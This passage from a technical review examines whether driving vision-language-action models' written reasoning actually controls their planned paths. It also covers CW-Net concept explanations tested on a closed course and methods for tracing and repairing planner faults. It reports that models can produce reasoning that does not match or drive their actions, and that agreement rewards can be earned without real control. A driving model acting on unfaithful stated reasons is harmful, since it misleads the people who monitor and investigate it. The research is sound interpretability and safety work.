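Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, and Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran similar tests in the CARLA simulator. An engineer could combine their methods as follows:

1. Run the model on a scene and record its text and path. Keep the images, the car's motion and the random seed the same for steps 2 to 5.
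2. Feed the model's own text back in by the route that the edits will use. The path should not change.
3. Replace the text with a paraphrase and measure how far the path moves. This is the effect of wording alone.
4. Replace the decision with one that contradicts it, such as "the road is clear, continue" for "stop for the pedestrian". Measure how far the path moves and in which direction.
5. Replace the text with shuffled words or meaningless filler of the same length. If this moves the path as much as the contradiction did, the meaning of the text is probably not responsible.
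6. Restore the original set-up, remove the object named in the text from every camera image, and let the model write new text and plan a new path. Check whether both change and whether they still match.
7. Repeat the contradiction in a closed-loop test, where small changes can add up.

Manalu and colleagues subtract the effect of the paraphrase in each scene. If $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path from the original text, $a_T$ the path after edit $T$, $a_P$ the path after the paraphrase and $D$ the average distance between two paths, the effect of the edit is:

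$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_P, a_{\text{self}})$$

### Five contradictory reasons at a green light

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report the result that casts the most doubt on whether written reasoning controls the driving. They used one nuScenes scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five alternatives: caution because a pedestrian is approaching, emergency braking because the light has turned red, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the text controlled the path, the five paths would diverge. The researchers also hid the camera images, the car's motion history or both.

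| Inputs available besides the text | Alpamayo 1.5 | OpenREAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and motion history | No effect | No effect |
| Cameras only | No effect | No effect |
| Motion history only | No effect | Some effect |
| Neither | No effect | Clear effect |

Chembu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo's path depends on images and motion but not on its written reasoning. When they removed all the text and kept the other inputs, the path stayed almost the same. But they judged the results from plots of the paths without reporting distances, and they tested only one scene, which cannot show how the models behave in general.

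The rest of the benchmark, which is much larger, tests 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes. For 1,000 of these, it provides a path that would suit a changed scene, such as one where the light is red. When the prompt described such a change, ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, OpenREAD's in 42.9% and Alpamayo's in 34.0%. Alpamayo's path changed meaningfully in the right direction in only 16.8%. These prompts require a model to plan for a scene that contradicts its camera images, which is not its normal task. The results show that the models respond poorly to hypothetical questions, but they don't show whether the models' own reasoning influences their normal driving.

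### Measuring the effect over hundreds of scenes

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four models, using 799 scenes from DriveLM (nuScenes scenes with added language labels) and 349 from an NVIDIA dataset. They repeated each test with three random seeds. The table gives $\Delta_T$ in metres, averaged over the path, alongside the effect of blanking the cameras. ORION's results are for the DriveLM scenes, and the other models' results are for the NVIDIA scenes.

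| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision negated | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Changing ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase did. For Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the text made almost no difference, but each of the three contradictory decisions moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

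The researchers describe the link between reasoning and driving as weak. But these percentages don't measure how much the text controls the driving. Blanking every camera changes the input drastically, whereas a new decision may require only a small change in the path, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. The distances also don't show whether the path followed the new decision or just changed in some other way.

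Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited text with their paths. When AutoVLA's text gave a direction of left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, the path matched the text in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than guessing. Although AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, changing the stated decision had little effect.

Alpamayo's result probably exaggerates the mismatch between written reasoning and driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows a case in which the model wrote that it would nudge left, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road bent right, and the car had moved left within its lane. A test that only checks which side the path ends on would count this as a contradiction.

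### Why the results for Alpamayo disagree

In both studies, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text hardly changed the path, so the action module can apparently work out an ordinary plan from the images and motion alone. The results differ for contradictory text, which had no visible effect in the green-light scene but moved the path by about half a metre or more on average across the NVIDIA scenes.

Nguyen and colleagues found evidence that written reasoning affects the driving. On an empty simulated road, they gave the Alpamayo 1.5 model text about stopping for a stationary car, and the distance it planned to cover in two seconds fell by 0.39 metres. Text about accelerating increased that distance by 0.08 metres. Both changes were small but in the right direction. The braking text had a large effect in closed-loop driving, where the car had travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds than it did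 with its own text.

They then put real obstacles in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text stating that the road was clear. The car always stopped when it used its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but still stopped every time for a car that filled the lane. The text seems to matter most when the visual evidence is weak. CARLA's images are out of distribution for Alpamayo, which probably makes it rely on text more than usual, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

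Strong visual evidence could explain why a false red light had no effect when the cameras clearly showed a green one, but not why the text still had no effect after Chembu and colleagues hid both the images and the motion history. Hiding them may have disrupted the action module, or the new text may never have reached it. If a test changes the words without recomputing the internal activity that the action module uses, the path will stay the same in every condition. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed this activity and checked that reinserting the original text reproduced both the activity and the path exactly. Chembu and colleagues describe no such check for their probe, so the cause is still unknown. For now, the larger tests are better evidence, and they show that Alpamayo 1.5's text has some influence on its path.

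Nguyen and colleagues also found that ORION's path agreed well with its text without depending on the text's meaning. *ORION* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, presents this kind of agreement as a sign that the model is interpretable. In the CARLA tests, the text and path agreed at least 74% of the time in every type of scene. But inserting text about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light lengthened ORION's planned three-second path by about 0.2 metres, when it should have slowed down. One of ORION's own texts shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.42 metres. Text of the same length that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.82 metres. These tests used ORION's normal simulator, so unfamiliar images do not explain the results. The text and path probably agree because both respond to the same images.

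### Rewarding agreement between text and action

Some developers now train models to act on their reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a form of reinforcement learning that Chembu and colleagues describe as rewarding good reasoning, a good path and agreement between the two. Software measures agreement by labelling the text and the path with actions from the same list, such as slowing down or turning left, and comparing the labels. Yu and colleagues list later systems with similar rewards, including WorkDrive, which is designed for roadworks.

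A model can earn such a reward without its text controlling the path, by learning to predict in words what its action module will do anyway. To find out whether the text controls the path, an engineer has to replace the text and see whether the path changes.

The two Alpamayo models offer a partial comparison, because Alpamayo 1.5 had this reinforcement learning and the released Alpamayo-R1 did not. Negating the decision moved the path by 0.10 metres in R1 and 0.60 metres in 1.5. In CARLA, text about a stopped car shortened the two-second plan by 0.07 metres in R1 and 0.39 metres in 1.5. These results fit the view that the training made the path depend on the text. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and learned from more data, so the reward may not be the only cause. Agreement on left and right did not improve. R1's path ended on the stated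 side in 59 of 121 scenes, about the same share as for 1.5.

Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo's output before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The training often improved the path even when a human judge found the reasoning unchanged or worse. They then trained their own model with a critic, Pinocchio, a second network that checks for inconsistencies in the five pairs. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five pairs were consistent in 61.4% of outputs after training with Pinocchio, against 43.4% after training that rewarded only an accurate path. The average path error was slightly higher with Pinocchio, at 4.32 metres against 4.17. Google's Gemini labelled the critic's training examples and also scored the results, which may have favoured Pinocchio.

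Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model responded properly in both text and path in five of them (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the model trained only for accuracy. These counts are too small to show that the training makes a car safer. The results also concern only agreement between text and path. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce perfectly consistent reasoning and still compute its path some other way.

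If the driving depended more on the written reasoning, the text would be more useful for diagnosis, but errors in it would be more dangerous. A false statement that the road is clear is harmless if it doesn't affect the driving, but in Alpamayo 1.5 the same statement led to collisions with pedestrians. Developers who strengthen the link between the text and the driving therefore also need to make the text more accurate.

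### Using written reasons to investigate a failure

Yu and colleagues checked the accuracy of Alpamayo 1.5's text in 150 pairs of texts and paths from simulated scenes rebuilt from real drives. They called a text reliable if the images supported its description, the proposed action was safe and the reason justified the action. Only 100 texts met this standard. Most of the others described something that the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. The text was reliable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases but only 16 of 42 lane changes. In 26 of the 100 reliable cases, the path didn't carry out the stated action, so only 74 of the 150 pairs had a reliable text and a path that followed it. The researchers chose the pairs for variety and one person labelled most of them, so the rates in ordinary driving may differ.

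An investigator therefore cannot assume that a logged reason caused a failure. Suppose ORION runs a red light just after writing that the light is green. In the CARLA tests, ORION gave the right colour only 54% of the time when it mentioned a nearby red light. But correcting the sentence might not have stopped the car, because text about a red light made ORION drive faster on an empty road, at an average of 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5.

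An investigator has a better chance of confirming such an explanation with Alpamayo 1.5. On one empty simulated road, the model wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it failed to finish the route in all four attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. The false text was probably helping to hold the car back, although a strong instruction to accelerate might also have overcome some other cause. A stricter test would remove only the false statements. To run that test after a failure, investigators need a log of the images, the car's motion and the random seed as well as the text.

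Mismatches between text and path also help in choosing which moments to examine. Among Yu and colleagues' 100 reliable cases, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, against 2 of the 74 that matched. Their best automatic monitor, which compares the path with both the text and the lane, found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, along with 18 safe ones. A person first had to remove the unreliable texts, and the monitor could not detect a dangerous plan that matched its text.

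A hazard's absence from the text is weaker evidence that it had no effect on the path, because Alpamayo usually writes a single sentence, which may leave out things that did. If the text omits a cyclist whom the car hit, the investigator still has to remove the cyclist from the images and see whether the plan changes.

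## Checking explanations in a real car on a closed course

A VLA's written reasoning can fail to control its driving because the images can also influence the planned path without passing through that reasoning. A planner would avoid this problem if every decision had to pass through named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built a system on this principle, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), and used it to drive a real car. They described an earlier version in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), and published the final study in *Nature* in September 2026.

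### How CW-Net puts concepts into the decision

CW-Net is a form of concept bottleneck model. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, describe the general design, which has two parts. The first part, $g$, turns an input $x$ into scores for a list of named concepts. The second part, $f$, makes the prediction $y$ from those scores alone:

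$$\mathbf{c} = g(x) \qquad y = f(\mathbf{c})$$

In one example, a model misidentifies a bird because it fails to detect the striped chest. A person can correct the score for that feature, and the model then recalculates its answer.

CW-Net adds this structure to a planner that can already drive:

1. The original planner processes the scene up to its last layer.
2. A new concept layer replaces that last layer and gives each named concept a score.
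3. A new decision layer uses the concept scores to rate the candidate paths.
4. The car follows the path with the best rating, and a display shows the concept scores to the person in the driver's seat.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions. A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels, but people chose CW-Net's concepts in advance, so the display cannot identify a false cue that nobody thought to include.

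Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading planners. That is reassuring about its average driving, but a planner with two new layers is a new policy, and it could match the original on nearly every scene yet choose a different path in the rare scene an engineer wants to explain. Before using CW-Net to diagnose the original planner, the engineer should run both on the recording of the failure and check that they choose the same path.

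### What the concept scores guarantee

If the decision layer receives only the concept scores, two scenes with identical scores must lead to the same decision. An engineer can also set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero, recalculate the ratings and see whether the car would still brake. The CW-Net researchers call its explanations causally faithful in this sense. This is a stronger property than agreement between a path and a sentence, because the scores are used to calculate the path.

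The concept with the highest score on the display may not explain the decision. The decision layer may give that concept little weight, or a concept with a lower score may have determined the choice between two paths. Showing how much each concept changed the chosen path would be more useful for diagnosis than showing only the scores.

A score can also carry information that its name does not suggest, a problem known as leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it mathematically. If $C_i$ is the true label for a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it and $Y$ the output the model has to predict, there is leakage when:

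$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $I$ measures how much information one quantity carries about another. In driving, the inequality would mean that the score for "close to cyclist" carries more information about the right path than the actual presence of a cyclist does. For example, the score might be 0.4% on an open road and 0.9% near a junction. Both values would look negligible to a driver, but the decision layer could use the difference to detect junctions.

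*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even when the named concepts had nothing to do with the task, and the leakage grew as the researchers increased the number of random concepts. Training the concept and decision layers together encourages leakage because the concept scores learn to carry any information that improves the final output. Kenny and colleagues trained CW-Net's two new layers together.

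Leakage does not lower a model's performance, so ordinary tests won't reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that an engineer could adapt to CW-Net. The engineer would train one simple classifier to predict braking from human labels of the concepts, and another to predict it from CW-Net's scores. If the second classifier is more accurate, the scores contain information that the concept names don't cover. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) offers separate measures of leaked information about the task and about other concepts, which could help identify the concepts responsible.

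The guarantee also covers only the planner. A car may have a separate emergency braking system that overrides the planned path, and CW-Net's concepts do not explain what that system does. This limitation mattered in one of the three track events.

### Stopping near parked cars

On a closed course, engineers can change the physical scene and drive through it again. This avoids the flaws of edited images, and the car keeps replanning as it approaches, as it would on a public road. Engineers can therefore use each of the three events to test a hypothesis about why the car stopped.

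In one event, the car stopped near parked cars. The planner may have been reacting to them, but the concept scores are weak evidence either way. For this event, Kenny and colleagues used a variant of CW-Net that calculated the concepts in parallel with the planner. The planner did not use the scores to choose its path, so the guarantee of causal faithfulness does not apply and the scores, like a probe's output, could not show what caused the stop.

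The engineer could test this directly by moving the parked cars and driving the same stretch several times at the same speed. If the car still stopped, the parked cars could not be the whole cause. If it drove on, the engineer could put them back one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

### Braking beside a cone

In the next event, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped.

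The failed prediction was enough to reject the driver's explanation, even without CW-Net. CW-Net's display offered an alternative explanation by indicating a stopped vehicle ahead where there was none. Tomov describes this as a hallucination based on the planner's training data, and writes that CW-Net's explanation helped the researchers understand and eventually resolve the problem.

If the car stopped without the cone, that would fit this alternative, but it would also fit a reaction to a kerb, a building or a mark on the road. To test the alternative, an engineer could replay the recording with the stopped-vehicle score set to zero. If the planner then selected a path without a stop, the score was necessary for the stop. The engineer would still need to find out what had raised the score. Changing other parts of the scene, or driving through a similar place elsewhere on the course, could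 narrow that down.

Even so, the researchers could use the concept to make a much more specific claim than "the car brakes too often". They could predict that the planner would stop on this stretch with an empty lane ahead, and a single drive could prove that prediction wrong.

### Stopping for a cyclist

The car also stopped consistently when it approached a cyclist. The safety driver concluded that it was responding to the cyclist, as almost anyone watching would have. If the planner was responsible for the stops, the cyclist concept should have risen as the car got closer, but it stayed below 1%.

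The driver became more cautious around the cyclist, and later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The planner lacked suitable cyclist inputs and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, but separate rule-based safeguards had stopped the car. MIT News describes the model as not properly configured to detect the cyclist. According to Tomov and The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, however, the car as a whole did detect the cyclist, but the planner did not base its decisions on that detection.

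This is the study's best evidence for diagnosis before deployment, because the low score gave the driver a reason to doubt a stop that looked sensible. A closed-loop test that counted collisions would have recorded a success every time, since the car never hit the cyclist. The planner's fault would have become visible only when the safeguards failed or reacted too late.

However, the fault was a missing input, which can be found in simpler ways. An engineer could compare the list of objects that the perception system detects with the list that the planner accepts. A log of which system ordered the braking would also have shown that the planner did not order it. The event does not show that CW-Net can find subtler faults, such as a planner that receives cyclist data but ignores cyclists partly hidden by a van.

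The score of less than 1% may not have reflected anything about that cyclist either. A classifier with no information about cyclists does best by giving every scene the same score, equal to the share of training scenes with a cyclist nearby. If that share was below 1%, the display would have shown less than 1% for every scene. An engineer can check for this before any track test by running CW-Net on labelled scenes with and without cyclists. If the scores are the same for both, either the planner lacks the information or the concept layer has failed to extract it, and both possibilities need investigating.

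### When a low score is the classifier's own mistake

In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues reported an $F_1$ score of 0.31 for the concept classifier. If precision and recall were equal, it would miss 69% of the cases where a concept was present, and 69% of its detections would be false. For rare concepts, this score is better than it sounds. If a concept were present in 1% of scenes, a classifier that marked it present in every scene would have an $F_1$ of only 0.02. The figure may not apply to the final version of the paper, but according to The Rundown, that version's supplementary results also show errors in concept classification.

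A low score can therefore mean that the planner doesn't account for cyclists, or that the concept layer has missed a cyclist the planner does account for. In the main design, the distinction matters mostly for diagnosing the original planner. CW-Net's decision layer depends on the scores, so a missed concept can cause a driving fault even if the original planner had none. In the parallel variant, a missed concept does not affect the driving.

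An invented example shows how much the classifier's recall matters. Suppose an engineer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the original planner ignores cyclists. The cyclist score always stays low if the planner does ignore them, but it also stays low whenever the concept layer misses the cyclist. The table shows how likely the fault is after the car has passed one cyclist, or four, with a low score every time.

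| Recall of the concept layer | Chance of the fault after one low score | After four low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 14% | 33% |
| 60% | 22% | 81% |
| 95% | 69% | over 99% |

With a recall of 31%, one low score hardly changes the engineer's view. The figures in the last column also hold only if the concept layer's mistakes are independent. Four approaches to the same cyclist in the same light could all produce the same mistake, so they would give little more evidence than one. Varying the cyclist, clothing, distance and background would give better evidence.

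Weak concept detection also makes the small difference in driving performance harder to interpret. If the concepts were often wrong and the decision layer had no other information, one would expect the driving to suffer. It may not have suffered because errors on rare concepts seldom affect the average, or because the scores still vary usefully with the concepts even when they fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Leakage could also explain it, in which case the decision layer would be driving well on information that the display doesn't show. The two figures come from different accounts of the work, so together they only justify running a leakage test.

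### Whether the explanations helped people predict the car

A correct explanation is of little help to a safety driver who cannot use it to anticipate what the car will do, so the researchers also ran online studies. In the preprint, 120 people took part, and the average improvement was 1.58 standard deviations (the effect size). If the study compared two separate groups with bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 87% of the time.

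The *Nature* version has different samples, so that effect size should not be quoted for it. One of its studies involved nine experts from Motional and 30 nonexperts. Another, on situational awareness, analysed data from 99 people who had passed attention checks. It used scenes recorded on public roads in Las Vegas to compare concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. The researchers found that the explanations improved people's predictions, including during surprising events in the 99-person study. MIT News calls the improvement significant but does not give its size.

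The speed and steering display makes the comparison fairer because both groups had something extra to look at. But the comparison does not show whether seeing the planner's concepts helps more than seeing any other description of the traffic. A third group could have seen a plain list of what the perception system had detected. In the cyclist event, that list would have included the cyclist, giving the driver more reason to hold their mistaken belief, whereas the planner's concepts gave the driver reason to doubt it. Comparing the two displays would show how often this difference matters. Another group could see concept scores from the wrong moment, to test whether people pay closer attention simply because there is a display.

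A person drove the car in the Las Vegas recordings, so this was an open-loop test of the explanations. Online participants had no car to control and could give the display their full attention. The researchers acknowledge that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a display for everyday use must not distract them. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 28 metres while its driver reads for two seconds.

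Studies of other concept bottleneck models suggest that the benefit depends on the task. Bogani and colleagues had 705 people judge either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person classified ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. The table shows the results for the emails.

| Help from the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
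| Its answer only | 81% |
| Its answer and the concepts | 83% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% |

The three groups that received help did not differ significantly, so most of the benefit came from the model's answer. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. This difference was barely significant ($p = 0.047$), but it is the result most relevant to a safety driver, who needs to notice when the planner is wrong.

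Across both tasks, Bogani and colleagues found that concepts helped when people considered the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and changed them to see what happened. Driving concepts such as "close to cyclist" are easy to identify. A safety driver has no time to experiment with them in traffic, but an engineer replaying a recording does. This suggests that CW-Net may be more useful for investigating test drives than for supervising a moving car.

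Explanations can also make people trust a model too much. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions* found that letting people change the concepts often increased their trust, but that this trust was sometimes misplaced. In the cyclist event, a low score instead made the driver more careful. A high cyclist score could give false reassurance, as a bright patch on a heatmap can.

### From hidden faults to avoided crashes

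The track results come from only three events, and Kenny and colleagues report that they left out a fourth. Even if the three had been a random sample of the car's surprising stops and the explanations had been right every time, the true success rate could still be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. The events were not a random sample, and the evidence that the explanation was right is much stronger for the cyclist than for the parked cars.

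Faults were also easier to find because the planner was, as Tomov describes it, an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. A planner close to release should have fewer obvious faults, and those that remain may involve combinations of conditions that no one has defined a concept for. The researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. They did not show that it finds more faults than deleting objects or searching for edited scenes would.

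In the cyclist case, the study shows that a concept display can make a driver suspect a real hazard before anyone knows its cause. It does not measure how often such hazards occur, how many the display would miss, or how many harmless stops would worry a driver. It also does not show that drivers would take over in time. CW-Net would prevent a crash only if the display revealed the fault and the driver understood it and took over in time, in a case where the safeguards would have failed.

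Engineers could test most of this on a closed course without waiting for crashes. They could stage hazards with dummies, randomly assign safety drivers to different displays, and record whether each driver takes over while braking could still prevent a collision. They would also need to include uneventful approaches to measure unnecessary takeovers. If drivers took over in time for 60% of hazards without concepts on the display and 75% with them, the engineers would need about 150 independent hazards per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To measure how much concepts help with diagnosis, they could give two groups of engineers the same recordings and the same number of hours, show the concepts to only one group, and count the faults each group found that a later drive confirmed.

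## Tracing a confirmed fault to its cause and repairing it

Suppose a closed-loop test has confirmed that a policy does not brake for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van while the car is moving at a steady speed. The engineer knows when the policy fails, but not why it learned to drive that way. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) treats locating a fault, explaining how it led to a failure and repairing it as separate problems. Masking objects while the car drives or switching off internal features may prevent the failure, but neither corrects the training that produced it.

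### Inputs, data or objective

| Cause | How to test for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | Check whether the planner received the necessary information in the failing frames | Supply it, or remove training examples in which the expert relied on it |
| Missing data | Count the training scenes that resemble the failure | Collect or generate more, with the right response |
| Misleading data | Check whether a false cue accompanies the right action in nearly all of those scenes | Add scenes in which the cue and the hazard occur separately |
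| Training objective | Check whether training gives the failing plan a low error or a high reward | Change the penalties or rewards, and train in closed loop |

Checking the inputs first makes sense because more data can't teach a policy to use information it never receives. CW-Net's planner, for example, lacked suitable cyclist inputs. A less obvious problem arises when the expert a policy learns from has information that the policy lacks. In CARLA, policies often learn from a rule-based expert with access to the simulator's exact data. That expert may brake for a pedestrian hidden from the policy's cameras, which trains the policy to brake for no visible reason.

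Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, made such an expert ignore road users outside the camera view and drive more slowly in the dark and in heavy rain. They trained the same planner on the same amount of data from the new expert. The planner's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark with routes of about two kilometres, although the expert drove no better than before. On Bench2Drive's much shorter routes, the planner's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

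If the inputs are adequate, the next thing to check is the data. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a test for misleading data, using an image classifier that had learned to associate a small patch with cars. The repair added counterexamples, which were images of other things with the patch. With these added, the share of predictions that changed when the patch appeared fell from 33.5% to about 10%. A control used the same images without the patch, to separate the effect of the counterexamples from the effect of extra training.

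A policy with good inputs and data can still fail if its training hardly penalises the failure. Braking half a second late, for example, may add little to the average distance from the human driver's path. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists this mismatch between offline measures and actual driving as a weakness of training strategies, separate from weaknesses in the data. *Senna-2* (2026) describes one repair, in which the policy drove in simulated environments built from recordings of risky, dense traffic, with rewards that balanced caution and efficiency. An engineer can check whether the data or the objective is at fault by first adding suitable scenes without changing the objective. If the fault remains, the objective is the more likely cause.

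### Finding the recordings responsible

To find misleading data, an engineer could in principle remove one recording, retrain the policy and see whether the fault disappears. This is impractical with hundreds of thousands of recordings, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, estimate how much extra weight on recording $i$ would reduce the policy's imitation error in scene $j$:

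$$g_{ij} \approx \phi_j^{\top}\, \hat{G}^{-1} \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are compressed gradients, which represent how each scene would change the policy's weights during training. The matrix $\hat{G}$ adjusts for how gradients vary across the ordinary training data. If the two scenes would change the weights in similar ways, $g_{ij}$ is positive and the recording should help. A large negative value suggests that the recording makes the policy worse in that scene.

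PAD combines these values over many scenes into one score per recording. It weights a scene positively if the policy drives better than average there and negatively if it drives worse. This may work for choosing training data in general, but it is unsuitable for tracing a fault, because a recording that would bring the policy closer to the human driver in a failing scene gets a lower score for doing so. An engineer should therefore use $g_{ij}$ for the failing scene instead of the combined score.

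To check their scores, Xu and colleagues divided synthetic recordings into five groups by score and retrained the planner DiffusionDrive without each group in turn. Removing either of the two lowest-scoring groups raised EPDMS, by 0.70 and 1.41 points, while removing the highest-scoring group lowered it by 1.30. These results support the scores for large groups but not for individual recordings. The scores were almost uncorrelated between planners (rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.11), so an engineer has to recalculate them for each policy. *CUPID* (2025) applies a similar method to robots but estimates each demonstration's effect on closed-loop performance, which would better suit a fault found in a closed-loop test.

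### Explaining a decision by past mistakes

In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) could calculate the exact effect of individual experiences because their driving agent was much simpler. This tabular agent learned by trial and error in CARLA. It stores the expected reward for each combination of situation and action in a table instead of using a neural network. Seven coarse features, such as speed and the distance to an object, describe the situation. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. The researchers logged every update to the table, so they could replay the log without certain updates and see how the table would differ.

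The researchers defined a bad experience as an update that involved a safety problem, such as a collision, leaving the road or passing too close to an object. They then made two altered versions of the agent, one without the bad experiences from the last part of its training and one that kept those experiences but not their penalties. The original agent completed a 232-metre loop with a parked vehicle and a pedestrian from 33 of 40 starting positions, while neither altered version completed it from any of them. However, the bad experiences made up 22% of the updates, and the researchers did not test removing the same number of ordinary ones.

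To explain individual decisions, Irfan and colleagues examined cases from three training stages in which the original agent succeeded and an altered version failed. From the altered version's last ten decisions, they took the latest one where the original agent would have acted differently, which gave 47 distinct decisions. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences behind the original agent's choice. Removing that group, or just its penalties, changed the choice for all 47 decisions, and for 46 the agent then chose the same action as the version that failed. A single experience was enough to change the choice for 25 of the decisions.

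In one example, the original agent braked and steered left, while an altered version accelerated straight ahead and soon left the road. The search traced the difference to a moment in training episode 435, when the agent had accelerated straight ahead in the same situation and left the road. With that experience in the log, the expected reward for braking and steering left was 6.14 higher than for accelerating. Without it, the expected reward for accelerating was 1.49 higher. When the researchers kept the experience but removed its penalty, braking and steering left still had the higher expected reward, by 0.48, so the penalty accounted for about three-quarters of the experience's effect. Separating the two effects could guide a repair, since engineers would add data if an experience were missing but change the objective if a penalty were too small.

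The 47 decisions came before failures of the altered versions, so they show why the original agent avoids certain mistakes, not why it makes others. Some also came too late to prevent the failure. When the original agent took over from an altered version at the explained decision, it reached the goal in only three of nine valid tests. In the other six, the car was at most 0.8 seconds from leaving the road, so an engineer would have to look for the cause in earlier decisions. The method also requires a tabular agent. In a neural network, one training example can affect decisions in many situations, so measuring its effect exactly would require retraining.

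### Generating data to match the failures

If the cause is missing data, an engineer can try to generate it. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, automated this process:

1. Run the planner on its training scenes and collect those in which the planned path hits something.
2. Give the camera views and the plan to GPT-4o, which attributes the collision to the foreground, the background or the weather and describes the cause. The three categories came from software that grouped keywords in experts' descriptions of 27 failures.
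3. Turn the description into a request for data, such as dimly lit scenes with unclear road markings, and find training scenes that match it.
4. Use the layouts and captions of those scenes to generate new video for all six cameras.
5. Retrain the planner on the old and new data, then repeat the process.

The table shows the results for UniAD on nuScenes. AIDE, an earlier method that Ma and colleagues adapted for planning, finds similar scenes in the existing data instead of generating new ones.

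| Data added to UniAD's training | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31% |
| Random copies of training scenes | 0.35% |
| Existing scenes found by AIDE | 0.28% |
| Generated scenes, without analysis of the failures | 0.31% |
| CorrectAD | 0.19% |

Generated scenes helped only when the researchers matched them to the failures. The improvement was much smaller for VAD, whose collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.20%.

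CorrectAD's main reported result is that it corrected 62.5% of failures on nuScenes and 49.8% on a private dataset. The published counts for UniAD do not clearly support the 62.5% figure. Over three rounds of retraining, failures fell from 22 to 14, a 36% reduction, and four of the 14 were new. The other ten were left over from the previous round's 16. Ten is 62.5% of 16, so the reported figure may be the share of failures that remained, not the share corrected.

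The diagnoses are also doubtful. In one rainy scene, both the experts and GPT-4o partly blamed a slippery road. But this was an open-loop test, which only checks whether the planned path overlaps another object, so tyre grip cannot have caused the collision. An engineer could test the weather explanation by editing out the rain and running the planner again.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) provides closed-loop evidence for matching training data to a planner's weaknesses. Its method generates dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles that target one planner's faults, and retraining on them improved on the original planner in every run. Retraining on untargeted dangerous scenes reduced SparseDrive's collision rate to 19.1% but left DiffusionDrive's at 38.8%, no better than before. With the untargeted scenes, planners also learned from the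 recorded path of a car that had not reacted to the danger, which may explain part of the difference.

### Steering attention away from a false cue

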